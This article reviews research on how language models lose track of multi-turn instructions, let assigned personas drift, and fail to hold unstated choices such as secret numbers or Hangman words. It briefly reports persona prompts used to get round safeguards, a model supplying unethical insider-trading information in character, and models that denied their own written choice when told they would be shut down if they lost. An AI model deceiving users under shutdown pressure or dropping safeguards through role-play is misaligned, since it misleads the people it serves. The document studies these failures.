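Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When a model received the pieces of an instruction as a list in a single message, it kept an average of 95.1% of its score on the original instruction. When the pieces arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. Scores fell even though the scoring favored the longer conversations by counting the model's best attempt, according to the 2026 conference version.

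They ran each task ten times to separate lack of ability from unreliability. They measured ability by the 90th-percentile score, which fell by 16%, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, which more than doubled to about 50 points. The same model could therefore often solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next.

Random word choice explains only part of this. At temperature zero, where the model almost always picks its most probable next token, GPT-4o's gap fell to 2.8 points when it received the whole instruction at once but stayed around 30 points when the instruction arrived in pieces.

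Laban and colleagues attribute the losses to models proposing complete answers too early, relying too heavily on those answers later, neglecting the middle turns, and writing long replies that introduce their own assumptions. Restating all the pieces of the instruction at the end raised GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved when given the full instruction at once.

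Ruth also gives Daniel facts about her family a few at a time. But small talk rarely requires the agent to combine them all into one exact answer, so it should expose fewer of these errors than a math problem.

### How a model's own replies mislead it

In all of these conversations, the model's context includes its own earlier replies, and the model may treat an error in one of them as an established fact. Şenol tested this by giving models the same user messages with and without their own replies. On 48 math problems presented in pieces, GPT-4o-mini solved 89.6% without its replies and 68.8% with them. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, but with so few problems, that difference could be due to chance.

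In a second experiment, models had to keep track of quantities such as budgets and stock over 100 turns. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even though the questions did not get harder. When Şenol replaced the conversation with a short, correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 0.52–0.59 higher than with the full conversation. The summary removed the old replies, shortened the text and supplied correct figures all at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped most. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, are small or old by current standards.

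When Şenol asked the models for the same answer several times, agreement among the answers fell far less than accuracy, and the wording became more alike. A model can keep repeating a wrong figure without contradicting itself. An observer who looks only for self-contradictions would miss the error, though the person who supplied the original facts might notice it.

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond when new evidence rules out an answer they have already given. They showed 18 models still frames from a video and asked questions about it, for example which object the user had in mind. Each turn then added one clue, such as a collision with something blue. The frames stayed in context, so the models could always check a guess against them.

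In the conversations with seven clues, 87.2% of first replies named a specific answer, although the one clue given so far fitted several. When a new clue ruled out an answer that had fitted until then, the 14 open-weight models repeated that answer 29–65% of the time. The four commercial models did so less often: 14.7% for GPT-5.4, 20.7% for Grok-4.3, 22.4% for o3 and 29.4% for GPT-4.1.

Repeating a wrong answer seemed to make models less likely to abandon it. Across the 18 models, the chance of abandoning a wrong answer on the next turn was 61.5% after the model had given it once, but 23.5% after it had given it four or more times in a row. Some of that decline probably reflects harder questions, which produce longer runs of errors, so Suresh and colleagues also edited the conversations. Inserting a wrong guess into the model's earlier replies reduced accuracy in all six models they tested,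 by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 28.9 for a small model. Deleting the model's replies before its final answer improved accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

An instruction to ignore earlier answers did not help the one model tested, so those answers seem to influence the model even when the user tells it to ignore them. Deleting them is a poor remedy for an agent with a persona, though, because that would also delete the details it has invented about itself, unless the operator had stored them elsewhere.

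### What remains in the strongest models

Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is split across several messages, but less than older models did. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated its tests on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used more demanding conversations. Over up to seven turns, the simulated user revealed details, revised details and switched to a related task, twice each. The last turn always returned to the original benchmark problem, so the scores are directly comparable. Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved when the model received the whole problem at once, then the percentage solved at the end of the conversation.

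| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |

The arithmetic result is the clearest, since it rests on 200 problems that these models almost always solve when given all the information at once. Differences of a few points in software repair, which had only 50 problems, could be chance. Some older models fell to zero there, partly because they ran out of tool calls, which is a different failure from losing track of the request. Companies have released newer models since.

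Reasoning before answering may help, but the evidence conflicts. In the video study, the reasoning models o3 and Grok-4.3 kept 94% and 92% of the accuracy they had when all the clues came at once, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and GPT-4.1 each kept 82%. In Laban and colleagues' original experiment, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others.

Real conversations show similar declines. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses threads of questions from real patients. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 on the opening question and 59.0 on the next one. Follow-up questions may be harder to answer than opening ones, and this comparison can't separate that from the effect of the conversation.

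Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop occurs because models misjudge what the user intends, not because they lack ability. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop. Their explanation fits the snowball problem, where three hours is a reasonable answer before the user mentions the melting. It doesn't explain as well why a model repeats an answer that a later clue has ruled out.

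The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured it on question answering, with and without software that searches for relevant documents. Without the search, spreading a question over several turns lowered performance by 4.0 points. The changed wording accounted for 2.5 of those points and the turns themselves for 1.5. With the search, using several turns sometimes recovered part of the loss, because the software could search again at each turn.

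A model can also give up a correct answer too easily. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a DeepSeek model kept only 57–69% of its correct answers when users questioned them, depending on how the user expressed doubt. Anyone talking to an agent could test for this by questioning something it got right, although people also back down under pressure.

Training can recover much of the lost performance, at least in smaller models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to match their own answers to complete instructions when the same information arrived in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The training needed no stronger model as a teacher, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that the models already had the ability.

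## Why does an assigned persona fade, and can it be held steady?

An agent can lose its character even while the description of it is still in the context window. Paul, the agent that Fraile Navarro examined, failed because its software had stopped sending the persona text. Daniel might still end the fortnight thanking Ruth for sharing and giving her numbered options, even if his software sent the full description with every request.

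The fading of an assigned persona, called persona drift, is harder to measure than contradiction because no single message has to be false. The agent's manner, mood or apparent beliefs may change, and each measure detects only some of these changes.

### Measuring drift

One method is to ask the agent the same questions before a conversation starts and again at later points. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this with simulated clients who were talking to an adviser, asking them about their concerns, emotions and motivations. They compared the answers with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists:

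driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

E(A₀) is the list for the answer before the conversation, and E(Aₜ) is the list for the answer at turn t. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If it were 0.95 at turn 5 and 0.70 at turn 20, drift would have grown from 0.05 to 0.30. The score measures the size of a change but not its direction or cause, so an anxious client who feels better after good advice would also score as drifting.

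Questions asked mid-conversation to test a persona become part of the conversation and may alter what follows. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying the conversation at a chosen point, asking the question in the copy and then discarding the copy. Direct questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still answered in character when asked about themselves, while their behavior in open conversation moved away from the persona.

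Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge model read the conversation itself. In the formulas below, P is the persona prompt, r₁ to r_T are the agent's messages, and J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds message y consistent with text x and 0 if not.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of messages that fit the persona prompt: (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ).
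- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of messages after the first that conflict with no earlier message: (1/(T−1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), where i runs over the earlier messages. Because of the minimum, a single conflict is enough to fail a message.
- **Q&A consistency** uses K questions about the persona, such as what job the character has. After each turn, a model answers them from the conversation so far. The score is the share of these answers, âₜₖ, that match the answers taken from the prompt, aₖ: (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ).

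Suppose Daniel sends Ruth four messages. He says hello, writes that he has never left Canada, recalls a summer in Lisbon, and complains about marking essays. His prompt-to-line score is 3/4, because only the complaint about essays conflicts with the prompt, which says he is a carpenter. His line-to-line score is 2/3, because only the Lisbon message conflicts with an earlier one. Each score misses the error that the other catches. The line-to-line score also compares messages two at a time, as Nie and colleagues' classifier did, so it would miss the inconsistency over Ellie's age.

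Abdulhai and colleagues scored three small open-weight models playing students, patients and chat partners in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. Line-to-line consistency, which measures whether a model's messages agree with each other, was at least 0.90 in seven of the nine combinations of model and role. Prompt-to-line consistency, which measures whether messages fit the assigned persona, ranged from 0.51 to 0.96. As a chat partner, Llama-8B scored 0.99 line-to-line and 0.62 prompt-to-line, so it almost never contradicted itself, but more than a third of its messages did not fit its persona. Someone in Ruth's position could not see that failure without the operator's prompt.

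These scores depend on the judge. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time on average, and the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement was much lower for Q&A consistency in open-ended chat, at just under 50%.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure drift from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A trait such as irony corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, and projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the trait is present. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* applies this method to 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google. When the simulated user was ironic or diplomatic, the model's activations shifted to match, although nobody had told it to imitate the user.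 A separate model judge and simple features of the text confirmed that the replies had changed too.

### How far personas fade

In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between two copies of LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. But the two models also influence each other, so such an experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the partner.

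In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) fixed the user's messages in advance instead of using a second model. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models, among them Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking for example about a favorite book. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. To ask the same test questions after short and long histories, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points and put the questions after each cut.

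The characters faded on every measure of fidelity: knowing their own background, keeping their style of speech, and avoiding remarks such as saying they were language models. They faded faster when the user wanted practical help. Their answers to a personality questionnaire shifted from the character's traits toward those of the same model with no persona. By the end, software that looks for wording typical of one group of texts found 41% fewer patterns separating the persona's replies from the plain model's. After 102 rounds, Gemma playing Lestat refused to answer a violent question that it had answered at the start.

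Personas faded less in larger models, though even the largest had a significant gap between the first and last rounds. The characters are also famous, so the models' training data included text about them. An invented character, such as a carpenter, would lack that support and might fade sooner, but the experiment did not include one.

A model with no assigned persona can drift too, because the default assistant is itself a character. Ding and colleagues showed 23 models the text of a real 1,242-turn session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At 12 points, they asked questions such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge scored each reply from 0, for a personal answer with no hedging, to 3, for the cautious manner of the default assistant. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session.

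Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Nvidia's models. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically said it had no favorite programming language, but deep in the session it immediately named Python and explained why. Claude had written the session, so the other companies' models were continuing a transcript written by a different model, and their own sessions might affect them differently.

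Much of this drift came early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 after 25. Claude Opus 4.1 did not drift noticeably in 1,500 steps. Across 57 donated sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Compaction, the summarizing of older turns, neither reset the gap nor made it worse.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its pattern. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.165 according to the main judge but only 0.037 according to a panel of five, and some judges found a gap in the opposite direction. The judges agreed, however, on which models drifted more. Newer models are not reliably steadier. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

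The two experiments have opposite implications for recognizing an AI agent. The fictional characters came to sound more like an assistant, while the coding assistants came to sound more like a person with tastes and moods. The coding assistants still described themselves as AI when asked who they were.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics and compared the replies using embeddings. Some debates were between copies of one model and some were between different models. When a model debated its copy, its final replies clustered in their own region of the embedding space, largely regardless of topic. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend.

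When two different models talked, each usually moved toward the region where its partner would have ended up. Ko and Geiping scored this pull as 0 if a model finished where it would have finished with its own copy, and 1 if it moved all the way to its partner's region. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. But much of the movement was in neither model's direction, so the models were not simply averaging their styles. Some GPT models also failed to hold their assigned opinions, growing more favorable to a proposal they had been instructed to oppose.

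### Fading attention and the default assistant

A common explanation is that the persona prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. An attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it can attend to. If it did so evenly, a 200-token persona prompt would receive 20% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.4% in one of 50,000. Real heads are far more selective, but they still have more tokens to attend to besides the prompt as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues proposed this account in 2024 and designed a modification, split-softmax, that guarantees the prompt a minimum share of the attention.

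Some evidence supports using reminders. A reminder in the recent conversation affects a model more than the same words at the start. In Ding and colleagues' tests on four Claude models, a reminder in the latest exchange beat a similar one in the system prompt every time, by 0.15 to 0.43 points on a three-point scale.

But length cannot be the only cause. The real coding session changed most models' replies more than filler of equal length did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that practical requests weakened a persona faster than interviews did, even after controlling for the number of tokens. Fading attention also does not explain why a weakened character would turn into an assistant rather than somebody else.

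Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies, and averaged the activations over the replies that played the role well enough. They did the same for each model answering as itself. The main direction along which these averages differed was much the same in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, with the default assistant close to the extreme, and roles such as bard and hermit were at the other.

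Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. To check that this direction affects behavior, they shifted the activations along it, a technique called steering. When Qwen was instructed to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant made the models less willing to adopt harmful characters.

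They then tracked the axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on how far it had already drifted.

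In one case, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its activations moved far from those of the assistant. They stayed there when users asked about the broker's background, but moved back when users asked for explanations and practical advice. Qwen had supplied unethical information earlier, but eventually refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that personas faded faster when users wanted practical help. If the same holds for Daniel, Ruth would probably bring out the assistant in him more readily by asking how to treat damp in a wall than by telling him about her divorce.

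Abdulhai and colleagues point out that the cheerful, helpful manner that training instills is a poor fit for a simulated depressed patient. Simulated patients tended to be "cured" after a few turns of sympathy. But conversations don't always return to this default, since Lu and colleagues' models left it without being instructed to. Ding and colleagues also tested the axis in Qwen 3 32B after a coding session. Steering moved the model's activations back toward the assistant, but the judge's scores did not recover, so the axis captures only part of what people would recognize as the assistant's manner.

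The two explanations fit together reasonably well. Fading attention would weaken the persona's influence, and the model's training and the latest messages would determine what replaces it.

### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues used their own measure as a training signal. Llama-3.1-8B held whole conversations in a persona, and the judge gave each message a prompt-to-line score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model's weights to make messages like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training used about 39,000 lines of conversation and needed no human labels.

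Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students, and it stayed high in longer conversations. The method also beat two alternatives that learned from fixed examples. The paper's headline claim of cutting inconsistency by over 55% matches only the open-ended task, and a 58.5% rise in consistency is not the same as a 58.5% fall in inconsistency.

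The main scores come from the same kind of automatic judge that supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement. In Nie and colleagues' work on BlenderBot, contradictions almost vanished according to the classifier that had helped choose the replies, but not according to people. Abdulhai and colleagues also had people rate the trained model, and those ratings supported the improvement, but they covered only ten conversations. The test conversations reused existing personas, so the gain for a new character is uncertain. None of them resembled Kim and colleagues' interrogations, which put a persona under much more strain.

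A steadier persona may also be less lifelike. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and could penalize a justified change of tone or opinion. For example, a real patient might sound more hopeful after a good session, but a model trained to play that patient consistently could learn not to.

### Reminding the model who it is

Operators who use a commercial model usually cannot retrain it like this, but they can change the text it receives. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four model judges rated the student on 18 symptoms, such as distractibility, scoring each from 0 to 3 for a total between 0 and 54.

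The reminders either repeated the whole persona prompt or told the model, in two sentences, to remember its persona. They arrived on a fixed schedule or whenever the judges' score had moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, one of the four models also acted as a monitor. It compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had faded or grown too strong. The last column compares how quickly the scores fell after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work.

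| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

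Without reminders, the student had lost nearly three quarters of the visible symptoms by the end. The reminders all slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Reminding the student only after drift appeared worked no better overall than following a schedule, perhaps because such corrections always come late. With tailored instructions, most of the remaining loss came before the first instruction could take effect, which again suggests that much of the drift happens early.

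The ordinary reminders stopped working quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady over stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one. The software removed each reminder after one reply, so their short effect is partly a result of the design.

The 87% result needs some caution because the model writing the instructions could see the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that decided the final score, so it could tailor the instructions to them. The model also aimed to match the agent's own early behavior, which may differ from that of a real student with ADHD. The method also takes a lot of computation, since four models rate the conversation every four turns and one of them also writes the corrections.

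Ding and colleagues restored the default assistant for longer by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens. It reminded the model that it was an AI without personal preferences and gave an example of a terse reply. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without the exchange and 2.91 with it, out of a maximum of 3. The improvement lasted for at least 100 more messages. Unrelated exchanges of the same shape raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so some of the benefit comes from any orderly interruption.

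The two kinds of reminder aren't directly comparable, because Ding and colleagues left theirs in the conversation. Still, Ding and colleagues were reminding a model of the character it already had from training, whereas Leins and colleagues were reminding a model of a character that conflicted with its training. Daniel's operator would face the second task, which is harder.

When both speakers are agents, a simpler fix is to label the transcript clearly. Each model receives a transcript of what both have written, and if it can't tell which lines are its own, it may start to copy its partner, a failure known as echoing. Luo and Laban's software stores the conversation with neutral speaker names and relabels it before each reply, so that each agent sees its own lines as "self" and the other's as "partner". They tested this with 50 personas and three models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus.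 Drift fell in all three, most clearly in answers about emotions, and human checkers found no echoing. The conversations were at most 20 messages long, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit lasts in longer ones.

### Holding the activations in place

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift inside the model with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, the successive stages of computation in the model, they change the activations h according to this rule:

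h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 4, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6v and brings the projection up to 10. The rule therefore changes the activations only when they move too far from the assistant end of the axis.

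Lu and colleagues set τ at about the assistant's typical value and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with prompts that assign a harmful character to get around a model's safeguards. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. In one conversation, unmodified Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious. In a replay with the cap, it responded with appropriate caution.

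Capping requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not give to customers who use their models over the internet. Lu and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models that were well behind the leading ones. Capping also protects only the default assistant, so it would pull Daniel away from the dry carpenter and toward the helpful list-maker. His operator would need a similar limit based on Daniel's own character, which Lu and colleagues did not test.

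## Can an agent keep to a fact it has never stated?

A persona prompt may lose influence, but the model can still reread it. Other facts about a character are not written down anywhere. Suppose Ruth asks Daniel to think of a number between 1 and 10 without telling her, and he replies that he has one. The model that writes his next message receives her request and his reply, but neither contains the number. Shanahan and colleagues made the same point about twenty questions, which an agent can play without ever picking an object.

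*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies the ability that Daniel lacks here. Latent state persistence means choosing something without stating it, such as a number, and keeping to it. Failure to do this is a promising sign of an AI agent, because a person can easily hold one number in mind.

### Thinking of a number

Huang and colleagues tested indirectly whether a model holds a number in mind without stating it. Each conversation opened with a request to think of an integer between 1 and n and not say it, followed by a prewritten reply in the model's name confirming that it had done so. The user then asked whether the number was i, and the model had to answer yes or no. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each value of i, with a new conversation every time.

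Suppose the speaker picks a number x before hearing the question and answers honestly. The answer to question i is then yes exactly when x equals i, so P(yes to i) = P(x = i). Since x always has exactly one value between 1 and n, the probabilities must add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to n) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = n) = 1

The rates of yes answers sum to 1 even if the speaker favors some numbers. Someone who picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40% will say yes to those numbers at those rates and never to the rest. If the sum is far from 1, the speaker either did not fix a number beforehand or did not answer honestly.

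Huang and colleagues calculated the sum for 17 models with n = 10. These are some of the results:

| Model | Sum of the ten "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Eleven of the 17 models had a sum below 0.05. GPT-4.1 said no to every number in every conversation, although it was supposed to be thinking of one of them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model giving the likelier answer to each question, which is "no" because any single guess is wrong nine times out of ten.

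A sum near 1 does not prove that the model chose a number. An agent that rolled a ten-sided die at every question and said yes on a 7 would also have a sum of 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 for ten numbers, a difference from 1 that chance could explain, but it scored 2.18 for three numbers, 1.6 for five and 0.08 for twenty.

When models did say yes, it was most often to 7. The August version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations and to 6 in 20%. People also favor 7 when they pick a number, so the preference doesn't distinguish agents from people. With most of the randomness removed, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and the sum was 0.985. A model with a permanent favorite number would produce the same result even if it made no choice in any particular conversation.

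The test puts reasoning models, which write out private reasoning before they reply, at a disadvantage. Because the confirmation was a fixed sentence, these models apparently had no turn of their own to pick a number before the question.

### Answering many questions about one choice

Huang and colleagues' second test is a long version of twenty questions. The model secretly chooses an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing its volume, length, weight, density or hardness with that of other objects, for example whether it is heavier than an elephant. The researchers had ranked 60 objects in advance, and they counted a contradiction as soon as no object fitted all the answers so far. In 200 games, GPT-4o contradicted itself after an average of 74.55 questions and finished 13.5% of the games without a contradiction. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after an average of 41.43 questions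 and did so in every game.

A player who has chosen an object only has to check each question against it, while a player who hasn't must work out which answers are still possible. Suppose the object is a number from 1 to 10, and the player has already said that it is above 5, odd and not 7. A player who is thinking of 9 will say yes to "Is it 9?" without recalling those answers, but a player with no number in mind has to combine all three to see that only 9 is left. Each new answer gives the second player another condition to check, and no later answer can repair a contradiction.

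Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, calculated how quickly occasional slips add up. They used Bulls and Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. A simulated host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth guess. A host that took them into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games, and this rose to 41% when it used them on 80% of turns.

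However, GPT-4o's trouble with the object game comes only partly from the lack of a fixed choice. When Huang and colleagues told the model at every step which object it had chosen, it still finished only 21% of games without contradicting itself. Supplying the correct rankings as well raised this to 27.5%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is holding on to the choice, but their figures suggest that most of the contradictions had another cause, such as getting the comparisons wrong.

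An agent can also change its choice without contradicting itself. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, describes a test in which a model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and it changed at least once in every game. Yet an automatic judge found no contradictions in its replies to the other player.

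DeepSeek-V3.1 openly contradicted itself in 81% of its number games. When it reasoned before each reply, that fell to 29%, but the number it named in the copies changed more often, on 54% of turns instead of 38%. Better reasoning may therefore make it harder for an observer to notice that the model has not chosen a number, without leading the model to choose one.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to describing these changes as a shift in the model's beliefs. The question in the copy is new text, and the answer shows only which item the model favors after reading it. Like Shanahan and colleagues, Shkolnikov points out that games identical up to the last question can still end with different answers, so the model cannot have settled on one earlier. If so, "drift" is the wrong word, because the model never made a choice to drift from. Either way,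 the answer an observer gets can depend on when they ask.

The workshop researchers also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its answers in the copies close to its first answer. After this training, the answers changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every game.

### Hangman and private notes

In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses it letter by letter. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot answer according to a fixed word while that conversation still leaves more than one word possible.

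Suppose the secret word might be "planet" or "puzzle" and the other player asks whether it contains an A. The right answer depends on the word, but the conversation so far is the same in both cases. The model therefore computes the same probability of saying yes, so it cannot reliably be right in both.

The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. An agent that always picked "planet" could answer correctly every time without storing anything, just as a model that always picked the same number could pass the number test. Models do pick some answers more often than others, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, picked "planet" most often. But it still failed most of Baldelli and colleagues' tests when it had access only to the conversation.

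The tests used Hangman and a medical exercise in which the agent plays a patient with a hidden condition. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular one of five candidates. All five fitted the conversation so far, and one was the secret the agent had revealed. To pass, the agent had to say yes to that one and no to the other four. Four open-weight models played 50 games under each experimental condition, and the table gives the range of their pass rates.

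| What the agent could draw on | Hangman | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note, updated when the model decided to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note, updated after every reply | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did little better than the bare conversation because they store what the participants have said. In one game, a system recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H but did not record the secret word. Such systems may still help an agent remember its conversation partner from one session to the next, which is what their developers designed them for.

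Baldelli and colleagues' remedy is a private working memory, a short note that the agent keeps and the user never sees. In the most successful version, software prompts the model to rewrite the note after every reply and adds it to the model's next input. One note gave the secret word as "puzzle" and listed the letters guessed so far. The notes were typically under 100 tokens long, while keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much text. Agents that decided for themselves when to write did worse.

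Qwen3-32B, which often revealed the patient's condition in the conversation, has the lowest score in the last row, at 18%. Keeping a secret in a private note doesn't ensure that the model will use it properly.

In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), three models played twenty questions and had to write their chosen object in every reply. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked about a different candidate in each copy. Under ordinary rules, no model denied all the candidates. When the models were told they would be shut down if they lost, Qwen3-235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. An agent can therefore deny a choice it has written down.

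### Current models

Commercial assistants had the same weakness in November 2025, when Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). All three said they had a word and answered a question about the letter A. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary showed it choosing "galaxy" on the first turn, then saying there was no A because the word was "jungle". When asked directly, all three acknowledged that they had no stored word.

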